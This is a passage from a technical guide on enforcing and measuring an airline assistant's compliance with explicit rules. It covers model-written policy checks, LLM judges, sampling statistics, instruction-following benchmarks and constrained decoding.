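The airline can avoid some of these problems because its rules are the same for every reply. NSVIF has to build new checks for each instruction, which takes several model calls. The airline can instead write the word counter once, have someone review it, and let the application pass each reply to it directly. An LLM judge or guard model would then handle only rule B.

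### When the check enforces a different rule

The airline has three rules, but real policies can run to many pages, and writing a check for each clause takes time. One shortcut is to have a language model write the checks. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules to keep a simulated household robot from doing dangerous things. They gave o1 a description of the robot, some sample rules and a tenth of the risky cases, then tested its rules on the rest.

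Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, and Yu and colleagues cite both figures. If unsafe actions are the positive class, that recall means the rules missed about 29% of the unsafe cases. But Wang and colleagues' description of the experiment defines 95.56% as the share of risky cases in which the rules intervened, which would mean the rules missed only about 4%. These descriptions can't both be right, so the experiment doesn't establish how many unsafe actions get past rules written by a model.

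Some of o1's rules were too narrow. In a related test with an agent that runs code, its rules protected the configuration files named in the examples but not similar files. Other rules were too broad. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Wang and colleagues recommend wording such vague guidelines more precisely.

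Yu and colleagues studied the mistakes systematically. Their system, NOMOS, turns a written policy into rules that a program checks before each tool call. A language model reads every clause and proposes candidate rules, each of which pairs a condition from a list that people prepared with the tools it should apply to. NOMOS repeats this five times and keeps the candidates that appear in a majority of the attempts. Before the vote, a program checks each candidate for defects that would stop it from working as a rule. The program uses no language model, only the candidate, the tool descriptions and two small tables about the conditions.

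The researchers applied NOMOS to the airline and retail policies in τ²-Bench.

| Defect | Example | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Customers must be authenticated before any tool runs, including the tools that authenticate them | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read data | The customer must approve a flight-status lookup | 5 | 0 |
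| The condition needs information that the tool's request doesn't contain | An insurance condition on the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing in the system can satisfy the condition | Authentication where no tool performs it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | A compensation rule attached to all tools | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The defective candidates combined real tools and real conditions in ways that couldn't work. No candidate named a tool that didn't exist, so a search for invented names would have found nothing wrong.

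Yu and colleagues tested these checks by drawing a new set of candidates and processing it with and without them. With all the checks, NOMOS produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could function. With none, it produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not function, and five retail rules, three of which could not. One of these retail rules would have made every conversation fail, because it required the agent to authenticate the customer before using the only tools that could authenticate customers.

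The problem persisted with a stronger model. When the researchers used a commercial frontier model to read the airline policy, six of its 91 candidate rules needed information that the tool's request didn't contain, and another would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools.

### Rules that work but mean the wrong thing

These checks show that a rule can function, but not that it matches the policy. NOMOS turned a telecoms company's clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that passed every structural check but forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time when the company would want to send one.

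Yu and colleagues detected it by replaying the rule over recorded conversations. In conversations where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The airline can likewise run any new check over last month's logs before it goes live. If the check would have refused nearly every use of a tool in conversations that went well, the check is probably wrong. The method is less useful for finding a rule that permits too much, because the requests it wrongly allows produce no refusals to notice.

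People can make the same translation errors. The τ²-Bench airline policy says basic economy flights can't be modified, but it lets these customers change cabin if they keep the same flights. The rule NOMOS produced blocked those cabin changes too. Yu and colleagues had also written a reference set of rules by hand to measure violations, and it contained the same mistake. Comparing the two sets could not reveal the error, because both refused the same permitted requests. The researchers found it only when they had a separate LLM judge review refusals against the full policy and then examined the cases where the judge disagreed.

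Some clauses have more than one reasonable reading, and the choice between them can greatly change the results. The airline policy requires an agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. If the agent lists three changes and the customer says "yes" once, a strict reading allows only one of them. Under this reading, 66.3% of the changes made by an agent without NOMOS broke the reference rules, compared with 36.8% if one "yes" covers the whole list. With the NOMOS rules in force, 2.6% did under either reading.

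Rule C has a similar gap. Suppose the assistant tries to cancel an ineligible booking and the booking system returns an error. Feng and colleagues point out that a failed call violates a rule against attempting the action but not a rule against completing it. "Never cancels" suggests that only a completed cancellation counts as a violation, but the airline may well want to know about failed attempts too.

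A translation can also leave clauses out. NOMOS produced candidates from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. In the retail test, 40 violations got past the NOMOS rules, and 21 of them involved two clauses for which NOMOS had no rule. Someone who looked only at the alerts would never learn of these violations, so the airline should keep a list of every clause in its policy, with the check for each or a note that none exists.

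### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

An LLM judge reads the rule in its original words, so nobody has to translate it into code. However, including the rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that it affects the verdict. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verdict Without the Rule*, using five open models and cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. They kept each case the same but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from a different area, or reversed it by changing "must" to "must not".

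Averaged over the five models, deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of verdicts, replacing it 8.2%, and reversing it 7.0%. The four general-purpose models gave the right verdict in 90% to 92% of cases with the rule, and their accuracy without it was within four percentage points of that.

This is probably because most of the cases were easy. A model can guess that selling patients' medical records without their consent breaks a privacy rule, even if it hasn't read the rule. To examine this, Sadhu and colleagues selected the cases in which deleting the rule had turned a general-purpose model's correct verdict into a wrong one, which gave them 94 to 187 cases per model. Replacing the rule with a wrong one changed 73% to 100% of the verdicts in these cases. Some of that increase comes from the selection, since a case with the wrong rule also lacks the right one. Still, the models evidently used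 the rule in some cases where the description alone led them to the wrong answer.

The rule probably matters more to a judge with a short, clear instruction than the study suggests. The standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the important part was sometimes missing. The models were also older open ones, the largest with 70 billion parameters. When the researchers tested that model on contract questions, where the answer depends more on the exact wording, its verdicts changed 32% of the time.

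The fifth model, Llama Guard, was 51% accurate, about the same as guessing, and labeled nearly every case compliant. The researchers had put each rule into a slot designed for one of the model's fixed categories of harm. Qwen3Guard's 2% catch rate on DynaBench probably has a similar cause. A company that uses a guard model with fixed categories may not be able to enforce a new policy just by pasting it into the model's prompt.

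Sadhu and colleagues also tried a prompt that required the model to quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict. This didn't significantly improve accuracy for any model, and it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on the cases where altering the rule had made no difference.

For rule B, the airline can run a more direct test, because the rule conflicts with what many people consider good service. The reply "Your flight was cancelled, so we will send you a $100 certificate" breaks rule B, but a policy like the one in τ²-Bench allows it. The airline can give the judge this reply twice, once with each policy, and see whether the verdict changes. If the judge gives the same verdict both times, it is not applying the policy it received. A few dozen such pairs would test this better than a thousand replies that any sensible policy would treat the same way.

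## Measuring the model's violations and the checker's errors

Giving a judge the same reply under two policies shows whether it applies rule B (no promise of compensation) at all. This test doesn't show how many promises the judge will miss in real replies, or how many harmless replies it will flag. To measure these errors, the airline needs people to label a sample of its own replies. It can use the same sample to estimate the violation rate.

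### Labelling a sample

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw replies at random from the logs, whether or not the checker flagged them.
2. Have people label every reply separately for each rule, without seeing the checker's verdict. Two people should label at least some of the replies independently.
3. Run the checker on the same replies.
4. Count the four combinations of label and verdict, and compute the rates with a margin of error.

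The labels must record whether the output followed the rule, not whether it was good. Su and colleagues tried to test their checker on LLMBar, an older benchmark that pairs each instruction with two outputs and marks one as better. They gave up on it because the better output may still violate the instruction.

The two labellers will sometimes disagree about rule B. The share of matching labels makes their agreement look better than it is when violations are rare. Two people who each picked 2% of replies at random and called them violations would still agree on 96% of all replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

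kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For *MCJudgeBench*, a test set for LLM judges, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had three people label the same tenth of the data and found kappas of 0.81 to 0.93 between pairs. If the airline's labellers score far lower on rule B, the airline should clarify the rule before measuring any checker against it.

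### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the airline labels 1,000 replies and finds 20 break rule B. Its checker has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Checker flags the reply | Checker passes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reply breaks rule B | 18 | 2 |
| Reply keeps rule B | 49 | 931 |

The checker flags 67 replies, and only 18 of those flags (27%) are right. This share is the checker's precision on violations. With violation rate *v*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, it is

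precision = *vc* / [*vc* + (1 − *v*)*f*].

Precision depends on how often the model breaks the rule as well as on the checker. If a better prompt cut the violation rate to 0.2%, only about 3.5% of the same checker's flags would be correct. On a test set with 500 violations and 500 compliant replies, 95% of its flags would be correct. Many published test sets are close to evenly split, so their precision figures don't carry over to live traffic. The catch rate and false-alarm rate carry over better, provided the test outputs resemble the live ones.

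The share of replies that the checker flags is also a poor estimate of the violation rate. Here it is 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. Someone who knows the checker's error rates can correct for them:

*v* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*c* − *f*) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

But when violations are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same 67 flags would imply a violation rate of about 0.8%.

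### How large the sample must be

All three rates in the example come from a sample, so each has a margin of error. The 95% intervals, by a standard method for proportions (Wilson's), are:

| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 49 of 980 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| Catch rate | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |

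The catch rate is by far the least certain, because it is calculated from only the 20 violations. To narrow its interval to between 83% and 94%, the airline would need about 100 violations, which means labelling about 5,000 replies. If a sample of *n* replies contains no violations, the violation rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1% for a sample of 300.

Labelling only the replies that the checker flagged saves work and gives the precision, but it doesn't give the catch rate, because the missed violations are all among the replies that passed. Labelling a sample of the passed replies as well works in principle, but that sample has to be large. Suppose the same checker checks 50,000 replies in a month, catching 900 violations and missing 100. The missed violations are scattered among the 46,650 replies that passed, so a random sample of 1,000 of those replies would contain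 about two on average, and could easily contain none or five. The airline would estimate the catch rate at 100% if it found none and at about 79% if it found five.

### How often models break explicit rules

Public benchmarks give some idea of what to expect, but they can't replace the airline's own sample. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a set of writing tasks with rules that a short program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. The test has 541 prompts and 834 rules, according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), which uses it to compare training methods.

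IFEval can be scored strictly or loosely. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response that should be in JSON, a data format, but opens with "Sure, here is the answer:". It fails under strict scoring and passes under loose scoring. The strict score is usually better for someone who wants the rule enforced, because a program that expects JSON may fail on the extra line, and a greeting adds to the number of words a customer receives.

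In a comparison of nine models, *Eureka* (September 2024) found that the strongest followed every rule in 80% to 82% of IFEval prompts. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that even models with 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. They suspected that the models had become good at IFEval's 25 types of rule without becoming good at following rules in general. To test this, they wrote 58 new types of rule and attached them to 300 requests from real users. On this benchmark, IFBench, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

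Models from 2026 do considerably better. The next table combines scores published in May 2026 by Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, with the top three scores from *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing organisation Artificial Analysis.

| Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (medium) | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
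| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| Leading Claude models | 54.3% to 58.6% |

Even the best of these models fails about a sixth of the test. The ranking also differs from rankings of general ability. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index, but it scored about 20 points lower on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers concentrate their training on coding and tool use, and that this rarely improves instruction following. The airline therefore can't assume that a more capable model will break fewer of its rules.

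Many IFBench rules, such as keeping twice as many statements as questions, are harder than any an airline would want. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more businesslike rules. Seven models wrote marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos, with 1 to 20 rules in each prompt. All seven kept sentences to 25 words at least 99% of the time. But when the rule was to organise the text into lists using only dashes, Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66% and the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 7%. These are older models, tested in November 2025, so the exact figures matter less than the spread. A model's average over many rules is a poor guide to how often it will break a particular one.

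Rules in the same prompt can also affect each other. Nearly all the models were more likely to miss a target for easy reading when they also had to use certain keywords. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. If the airline adds a fourth rule to its prompt, it should measure again how often the model breaks the first three.

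### Counting by rule and by reply

A benchmark can measure the share of rules that a model follows or the share of responses that follow every rule, and the second figure is usually lower. IFEval reports both. A response that follows two of its three rules counts as two successes and one failure in the first measure, and as one failure in the second.

Suppose the airline's assistant breaks each of three rules in 5% of replies. If the violations are independent, about 14% of replies (1 − 0.95³) break at least one rule. With ten such rules, about 40% would. In practice, the violations may not be independent. If the same replies broke all three rules, the share would be 5%, and if no reply broke more than one, it would be 15%.

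The gap can be large in real tests. When Pyatkin and colleagues gave several models prompts with up to five rules, Llama 3.1 405B kept every rule in 21% of its responses and broke at most one rule in 44%. The airline needs the per-reply figure to estimate how many replies a perfect checker would block, and the per-rule figures to decide which part of its prompt to fix.

Some rules apply to only a few outputs. If 40 of 1,000 replies involve a cancellation and four of those 40 break rule C, the assistant breaks the rule in 0.4% of all replies but in 10% of replies about cancellations. The 10% is more informative because the other 960 replies could not break the rule.

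### Violations in long conversations

IFEval and IFBench mostly test a single response to a single request. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations with 50 user turns each and used an LLM judge to check every reply against all the rules then in force. Its rules, such as a ban on pronouns or a fixed phrase required at the end of each reply, come from real chats. It excludes rules that models tend to satisfy without being told to and rules that judges couldn't agree on.

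A turn counts as a success only if the reply follows every current rule. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell between the first turn and the last.

| Rules in the conversation | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule from the start | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three rules from the start | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| One rule at the start, with another at turns 11 and 21 | 65.4 | 40.0 |
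| Rules added and replaced at random | 27.2 | 9.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall, but with three rules it succeeded in fewer than 60% of conversations by turn 50. It is one of Google's smaller models, and the other ten models were open-weight, so the largest commercial models might do better.

Part of the 65-point fall comes from the number of rules, since the first reply had to follow one and the last had to follow three. The timing of the rules also seems to matter. From turn 21 onwards, both groups of conversations had three rules, but the models did worse when the rules had been added one at a time.

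When a new rule replaced the old one, the success rate returned to about its first-turn level and then fell again. This suggests that models follow recent rules better than old ones. Context length limits don't fully explain the decline, because in the random setting the user had stated every current rule within the previous 15 turns.

The rules in *SEQUOR* came from the user, whereas the airline's are in the assistant's prompt, so the airline may see a smaller or larger decline. Its sample should include replies from late in long conversations, because a test of only opening questions could miss most of the violations.

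### How well LLM judges do

For rule B the airline depends on a judge or guard model, so it has to know what kinds of mistake that model makes. MCJudgeBench tests judges one rule at a time. It has 141 instructions containing 653 rules in total. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote a response to each instruction, and people labelled every rule as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated. Lee, Koh and colleagues chose a small model because stronger ones would have broken too few rules to make a useful test. Even so, 555 rules were labelled satisfied, and only 33 partly satisfied and 65 violated.

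Seven models then judged the responses. Four of them were tested both with and without reasoning before they answered. Accuracy is the share of the 653 labels that a judge got right. Macro-F1 is the average of three F1 scores, one for each type of label, so the 33 partly satisfied rules together count as much as the 555 satisfied ones.

The table includes a hypothetical judge that always answers "satisfied". Its accuracy would be 555/653, or 0.850. Its F1 score would be 2 × 555 / (2 × 555 + 98) = 0.919 for satisfied rules and zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 would be 0.306. The last column gives the share of rules on which a judge changed its verdict at least once in five identical runs, with some randomness in the model's choice of words.

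| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfied" | – | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0.821 | 0.607 | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% |
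| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 0.836 | 0.569 | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% |

Only three of the 11 results were more accurate than the imaginary judge that never reads the response. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with about 560 correct labels, five more than the imaginary judge. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the other two, may have had an advantage because it belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the responses, and judges can favour text that resembles their own.

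The other judges can still be useful despite their low accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning was right less often than the imaginary judge but had the highest macro-F1. This means it must have recognised a fair number of broken or partly kept rules while wrongly rejecting some satisfied ones. An airline that wants to catch promises might well accept those wrong rejections, but it couldn't find such a judge by looking at accuracy.

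Most judges recognised satisfied rules reliably, did less well on violated ones and did worst on partly satisfied ones, which they more often called satisfied than partly satisfied. Vague assurances such as "I'm sure the airline will want to put this right" are the comparable cases for rule B. The airline has to decide whether these count as violations before it computes any rates. In MCJudgeBench, counting partly satisfied rules as violations raises the violation rate from 10% to 15%.

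Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models that the researchers tested with and without it. It raised accuracy for three of them and lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It mostly made verdicts less stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 2.9% of rules without reasoning and on 14.1% with it. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more consistent, and the improvement was slight.

Even after the researchers removed the randomness, judges changed some verdicts when only the form of the question was altered. Reordering the rules or changing the prompt's layout changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Rewording or rearranging the response without affecting the correct labels changed 3.6% to 7.5%. The new verdicts corrected mistakes about as often as they introduced them, so instability doesn't necessarily lower a judge's average accuracy, but the same reply may pass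 one day and fail the next. Before relying on a judge, the airline can run it several times on the labelled sample to see how much the catch rate varies.

Stability alone is no recommendation either, since the imaginary judge is perfectly stable.

### How benchmarks check their own judges

Benchmarks that use an LLM to judge other models usually report a test of the judge, but these tests differ in what they can show. Canaverde and colleagues took 500 pairs of a task and a rule, and for each pair had each of two models write one answer that followed the rule and one that deliberately broke it. The judge they chose, GPT-oss-120B, rejected 98.8% of the answers that broke the rule and approved 88.3% of those that followed it.

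The 98.8% probably overstates how well the judge catches ordinary violations. A model that tries to break a word limit may exceed it by hundreds of words, while one trying to comply may exceed it by only three. The MCJudgeBench judges, which assessed honest attempts, tended to be too lenient, as did the plain GPT-4.1 judge in Su and colleagues' test.

The 88.3% matters for *SEQUOR*'s own results. If the judge wrongly rejects 11.5% of compliant answers (it gave no readable verdict on the rest), a model that never broke a rule would score only about 88% with one rule, and about 69% with three rules if the errors are independent. The researchers inspected only some of the answers by hand, so some of those counted as compliant may have broken the rule, in which case the judge is more accurate than it appears. The decline over 50 turns is harder to attribute to the judge's errors, because the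 judge was given only the reply and the rule, not the earlier conversation.

Purpura and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ordinary outputs instead. Two experts labelled 250 randomly chosen responses, each for a single rule, and the researchers compared these labels with the judge's verdicts. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.82 and 0.83, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. Because the outputs were real attempts to comply, the test includes near misses that deliberate violations would leave out.

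But one agreement score for all the labels can hide a poor catch rate. If 0.82 is the share of matching verdicts, a judge that approved everything would reach it on a sample with 18% violations. GPT-4o-mini assessed eight of the benchmark's rules, and for six of them it approved at least 92% of each model's responses. It found no internal contradiction in any response from five of the seven models. The models may have been that consistent, but a lenient judge would produce the same figures. The agreement sample also averages only about 31 responses per rule, too few to measure a catch rate where violations are rare.

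MCJudgeBench avoids both problems by using real attempts and reporting results for each label. Its main limitation is that it has only 65 violations. A judge that caught 52 of them would have a measured catch rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 88%. All 65 also come from one small model. A stronger model may make subtler mistakes, and the airline would have to label its own model's replies to find out how many of them the judge catches.

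## Preventing violations while the text is written

Constrained decoding can enforce some rules without a judge by making violations impossible to write. It removes the tokens that would break the rule before the program draws the next one. This works if a program can determine from the text so far whether a valid output is still possible. Many rules about the form of an output meet this condition, but few rules about its meaning do.

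### Masking tokens one step at a time

Suppose the airline has a model sort incoming messages so that other software can pass each one to the right team. The software expects JSON with a single field, "topic", whose value is "delay", "cancel" or "other". Developers usually write such a requirement as a JSON Schema, which lists the fields of an output and the type or permitted values of each. A program called an engine then does the following:

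1. **Compile the schema.** The engine translates it into a grammar, which is a set of rules that define the valid strings, or into an automaton, which is a set of states with the characters that lead from one state to the next.
2. **Find the allowed tokens.** These are the tokens that can follow the text so far and still lead to a valid output.
3. **Mask the rest.** The engine sets the probability of every other token to zero.
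4. **Renormalise.** It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
5. **Sample and repeat.** The program draws a token, and the engine returns to step 2. The process stops when the program draws the end marker, which the mask allows only once the output is complete.

If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *V* is the set of allowed tokens, the masked probability is

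*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), summed over all *u* in *V*, if *t* is in *V*; otherwise *q*(*t*) = 0.

The table shows one message going through this process, with invented probabilities. For simplicity, it leaves out shorter tokens that spell the same text, such as `can`.

| Text so far | Model's likeliest tokens | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.70, `{"` 0.25 | `{"` 1 |
| `{"` | `topic` 0.60, `category` 0.30 | `topic` 1 |
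| `{"topic` | `":"` 0.95 | `":"` 1 |
| `{"topic":"` | `refund` 0.50, `cancel` 0.30, `delay` 0.10, `other` 0.05 | `cancel` 0.67, `delay` 0.22, `other` 0.11 |
| `{"topic":"cancel` | `"}` 0.90, `lation` 0.08 | `"}` 1 |
| `{"topic":"cancel"}` | end marker 0.80 | end marker 1 |

Without the mask, the model would probably have begun with "Sure, here is the answer", which the software can't read. In the fourth row, the model gave "refund" the highest probability, but the schema has no such topic, so "cancel" became the most likely value. The output is valid, but a customer who wanted a refund may end up with the cancellations team.

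*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) described an early version, in which a parser reads the partial text and returns the allowed tokens. The method needs the model's probabilities at every step, which OpenAI and similar services didn't give their customers. Since then, OpenAI and Google have built the method into their services, where developers only have to supply a schema.

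Compiling can be slow, which matters most when the grammar changes often. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) cites program synthesis, where every program may need its own grammar. But the delay now depends mainly on the engine. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found that the XGrammar engine compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Another engine, Outlines, took two to five seconds on average and as long as 19.5 seconds. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which introduces XGrammar's successor, reports that the new engine compiles most schemas in a standard collection within a millisecond.

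Masking can even save time. In most rows of the table, only one continuation is possible, so an engine can insert it without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token for Guidance, an engine that does this, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints.

### What masking guarantees

Masking guarantees the form of a finished output if the engine implements the whole schema correctly. It can enforce some rules that a monitor can't enforce just by stopping the program. For example, the engine can make every reply end with a disclaimer by blocking the end marker until the disclaimer is there.

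Masking doesn't guarantee that an unfinished output is valid. Applications usually cap the number of tokens, and a cap reached halfway through the example leaves `{"topic":"can`, which isn't valid JSON even though every token was allowed. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% across four formats. With masking, 96.2% of JSON outputs were valid, but only 81.4% of outputs in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Truncation is one possible reason some masked outputs were still invalid.

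Engines also differ in how much of the JSON Schema language they support. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six engines on most of them. The open-source engines ran with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and failed if they took more than 40 seconds to compile a schema or generate the output. The table gives results for two of the collections, one of tool calls and one of large schemas with 100 to 500 fields. "Reliability" is the share of accepted schemas for which the output was valid.

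| Engine | Tool calls: valid outputs | Tool calls: reliability | Large schemas: valid outputs | Large schemas: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 98% | 41% | 69% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 97% | 39% | 63% |
| Outlines | 95% | 96% | 3% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 93% | 28% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's service, which used its own model, rejected nine tenths of the large schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted. The open-source engines accepted far more but failed on many of them. One of these engines, Outlines, failed mostly because it timed out.

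An engine can also accept a schema and then enforce a looser one. Geng and colleagues ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 test categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance in only one. However, Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, so its engine's good results call for some caution, and all of these engines may have changed since early 2025. A developer can catch invalid outputs by running an ordinary schema validator on the finished text.

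Two engines that follow a schema correctly can produce different outputs from the same model. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) points out that JSON Schema doesn't specify where spaces and line breaks may go, and that most models are sensitive to them. In its tests, Llama 3 scored 73% with Outlines and 69% with XGrammar. A team that switches engines should therefore remeasure accuracy.

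### Valid outputs with wrong contents

Chavan tested five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks such as reading a receipt or writing tool calls. With masking, all five models produced valid output on all 14 tasks, compared with 11 to 14 tasks without it. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text instead of numbers. Masking allowed them to write only numbers for the prices, and those numbers were correct.

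Masking didn't help when the model got the task wrong. One task called for a web search followed by an email, and the smallest model wrote only the search, with or without the mask. That output was valid because the schema required at least one call. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls under XGrammar, and the scoring program gave it full marks even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models make fewer such mistakes but still make many. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. It included the schema in the prompt and scored form and content separately. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only about 80% of its values matched the reference answer, and the whole object was correct in 47% of cases. The scoring was strict, since "United States"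 counted as wrong where the reference answer was "American". Even so, a company that checks only whether its outputs fit the schema would miss nearly all of these errors.

### Which of the airline's rules a mask can enforce

For rule A (at most 120 words), the engine can count words and, after the 120th, remove every token that would begin another, so the limit always holds. But the mask changes nothing before the 120th word, because any shorter reply could still end in time. A model that starts a long explanation at word 100 will be cut off partway through. Requiring a full stop at the end would only add one after the 120th word, whatever that word was.

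Lee and colleagues, whose system attaches rules to database queries, recommend also stating the constraint in the prompt. They recommend using constrained decoding only for simple constraints of a kind found in the model's training data, so that the mask rarely forces the model into improbable text. Most replies will then end naturally, and the mask will enforce the constraint on the rest.

Rule C (no cancellation of an ineligible booking) depends on facts that aren't in the text. A schema can ensure that a cancellation call contains a well-formed booking reference, but ineligible bookings also have well-formed references. The application could look up the customer's bookings first and put only the eligible references in the schema. The rule then holds as long as that list is up to date.

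However, the mask can dangerously redirect a call to the wrong booking. Suppose a customer has two bookings and asks to cancel the ineligible one. Once the model has begun the call, the mask removes the ineligible booking's reference, and renormalising gives the other booking a probability of 1. The assistant then cancels the wrong flight without breaking rule C. To avoid this, the schema needs an option to select no booking, such as the value "none".

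Nobody can write a grammar for rule B (no promise of compensation), because a promise can take any form. The airline could have the model choose from a list of approved sentences. If none of them amounts to a promise, alone or in combination, rule B will hold, but the assistant won't be able to answer any question those sentences don't cover.

### Banning words

A more tempting approach to rule B is to ban words such as "refund". The simplest method, setting the probability of one token to zero, doesn't ban the word, because most vocabularies have separate tokens for "refund" with a capital letter or a space in front, and the model can also spell it from pieces such as "ref" and "und". An engine that tracks characters can block every spelling, but its designers also have to decide whether it should block "refundable".

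Banning the word completely still lets the model express the same meaning, because renormalising moves probability to the remaining words, including its synonyms. Suppose that after "We will", the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "refund", 0.3 to "reimburse" and 0.2 to "investigate". Banning "refund" raises "reimburse" to 0.6 and "investigate" to 0.4. The chance of a promise falls only from 80% to 60%, and the remaining promises are harder to find with a keyword search. The airline can ban "reimburse" too, but it can't list every phrase that makes the same promise, such as "you won't end up out of pocket". The ban also blocks replies that follow the rule, such as "We can't offer a refund for weather delays."

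Lee and colleagues suggest that a model could check some constraints on meaning while the text is being written, for instance after each sentence, and that generation could go back and resume from just before a violation. The airline could use this for rule B if it held each sentence until the check was complete. Any promises the judge missed would still get through.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

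A mask removes tokens that can't lead to a valid output, but it doesn't account for how likely each remaining token is to lead to one. Suppose the airline's model begins 90% of its replies with a long apology (opening A) and 10% with the flight's status (opening B). Only 1% of replies with opening A would finish within 120 words, compared with all replies with opening B.

Among the replies that keep to the limit unaided, the share with opening A is

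0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8.3%.

With masking, 90% of replies still begin with the apology, because a short reply is possible after either opening and the mask therefore removes neither. Nearly all of these replies then reach the limit, so the mask cuts off about 89% of all replies. The model could have written short, complete replies if it had started differently.

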